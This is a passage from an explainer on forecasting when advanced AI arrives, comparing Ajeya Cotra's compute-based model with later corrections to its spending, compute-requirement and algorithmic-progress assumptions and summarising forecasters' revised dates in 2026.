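| 10³⁵ FLOP | 2050 | 2050 | 0 |

Raising the spending ceiling would have more effect on the date for the highest requirement. Davidson's ceiling of 1 percent of world GDP is about four times Cotra's and would bring the 2050 date forward by two or three years. If algorithms also improve 3× a year without limit, spending growth of 2.4× a year has a little more effect but still moves the date only from 2036 to 2035.

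Correcting the spending assumption moves the tournament's forecast 29 years earlier, from 2086 to 2057. The corrected spending starts at $35 million, grows 2.4× a year and reaches the ceiling in about 2035. Cotra's slower growth also gives 2057, because spending still reaches the ceiling before then.

### The compute requirement

One objection to focusing on budgets is that the compute requirement was always the uncertain part of the model. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range that takes 34 years to cross at her growth rate even without the ceilings, and no one could directly measure which anchor was right. Hadshar also points out that spending and prices matter less if the requirement is low. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the example gives 2029 with Cotra's inputs and 2034 with the tournament's, only five years later.

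Alexander replies that the errors in the very high and very low anchors cancel out in the average, and that the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days, is near the middle. Keeping only that anchor barely changes the dates. He also argues that a wrong growth rate matters more than differences between anchors when a forecast covers about twelve orders of magnitude, because the effect of the growth rate compounds.

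The cancellation shows that the average doesn't depend on the strangest anchors, but the average could still be wrong, because all the anchors could be too high. Alexander isn't sure whether the method worked or Cotra was lucky. Crox's estimate also suggests that the requirement matters, since lowering it brought Davidson's date forward slightly more than faster growth did.

Alexander's point about growth rates is stronger. With Cotra's inputs, a requirement of 10³² FLOP gives a date of 2039, and 10³⁷ FLOP gives 2062. With the recent growth rates and no limit on algorithmic progress, the dates are 2030 and 2038. The requirement is just as uncertain, but the dates are 8 years apart instead of 23 because developers pass through the range about three times as fast.

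Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected more basically to the method because he expected researchers to find new approaches that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander answers that this hasn't happened and that progress has mostly followed the scaling laws. He thinks the shift around 2024 to using more compute while a model is answering did break the trend, but by too little to explain Cotra's error.

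Some readers of the retrospective disagreed, because letting a model reason for longer improves its results without a larger training run. Cotra's model had no separate term for this effect. It is hard to settle how much this matters, because such improvements can count as algorithmic progress or as a different use of compute. Either way, they make the price of one training run a weaker guide to when a given ability will arrive.

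Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued that Cotra's model was too confident because it used a range of values for the compute requirement but single values for variables such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the example, changing only that rate from 1.28× to 3× a year, with no limit on total progress, moves the date by 14 years. Using ranges for algorithmic progress and spending growth would have made early dates more likely than in Cotra's forecast, which gave an 8 percent chance by 2030.

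### The forecasters' dates in 2026

In Alexander's February 2026 summary, mainstream forecasts for human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. By 2026, her median for AI that could take over AI research was early 2030, according to *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a second-hand summary of forecasts. That milestone could come well before transformative AI, so comparing its date with 2040 doesn't show exactly how far her view has moved.

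In March, Ajeya Cotra (2026) also wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January predictions for software engineering that year already looked much too conservative. By then she worked at METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert.

Kokotajlo's median for advanced AI was about 2029 when he wrote his story in 2021. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

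Other forecasts gave later dates but were also moving earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering) put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Its author had been impressed by how well AI handled large programming jobs whose results are easy to check. The AI Futures Project's update early in the year likewise relied on newer METR data on the length of tasks models can complete, not on a new estimate of what a developer would pay for a training run.
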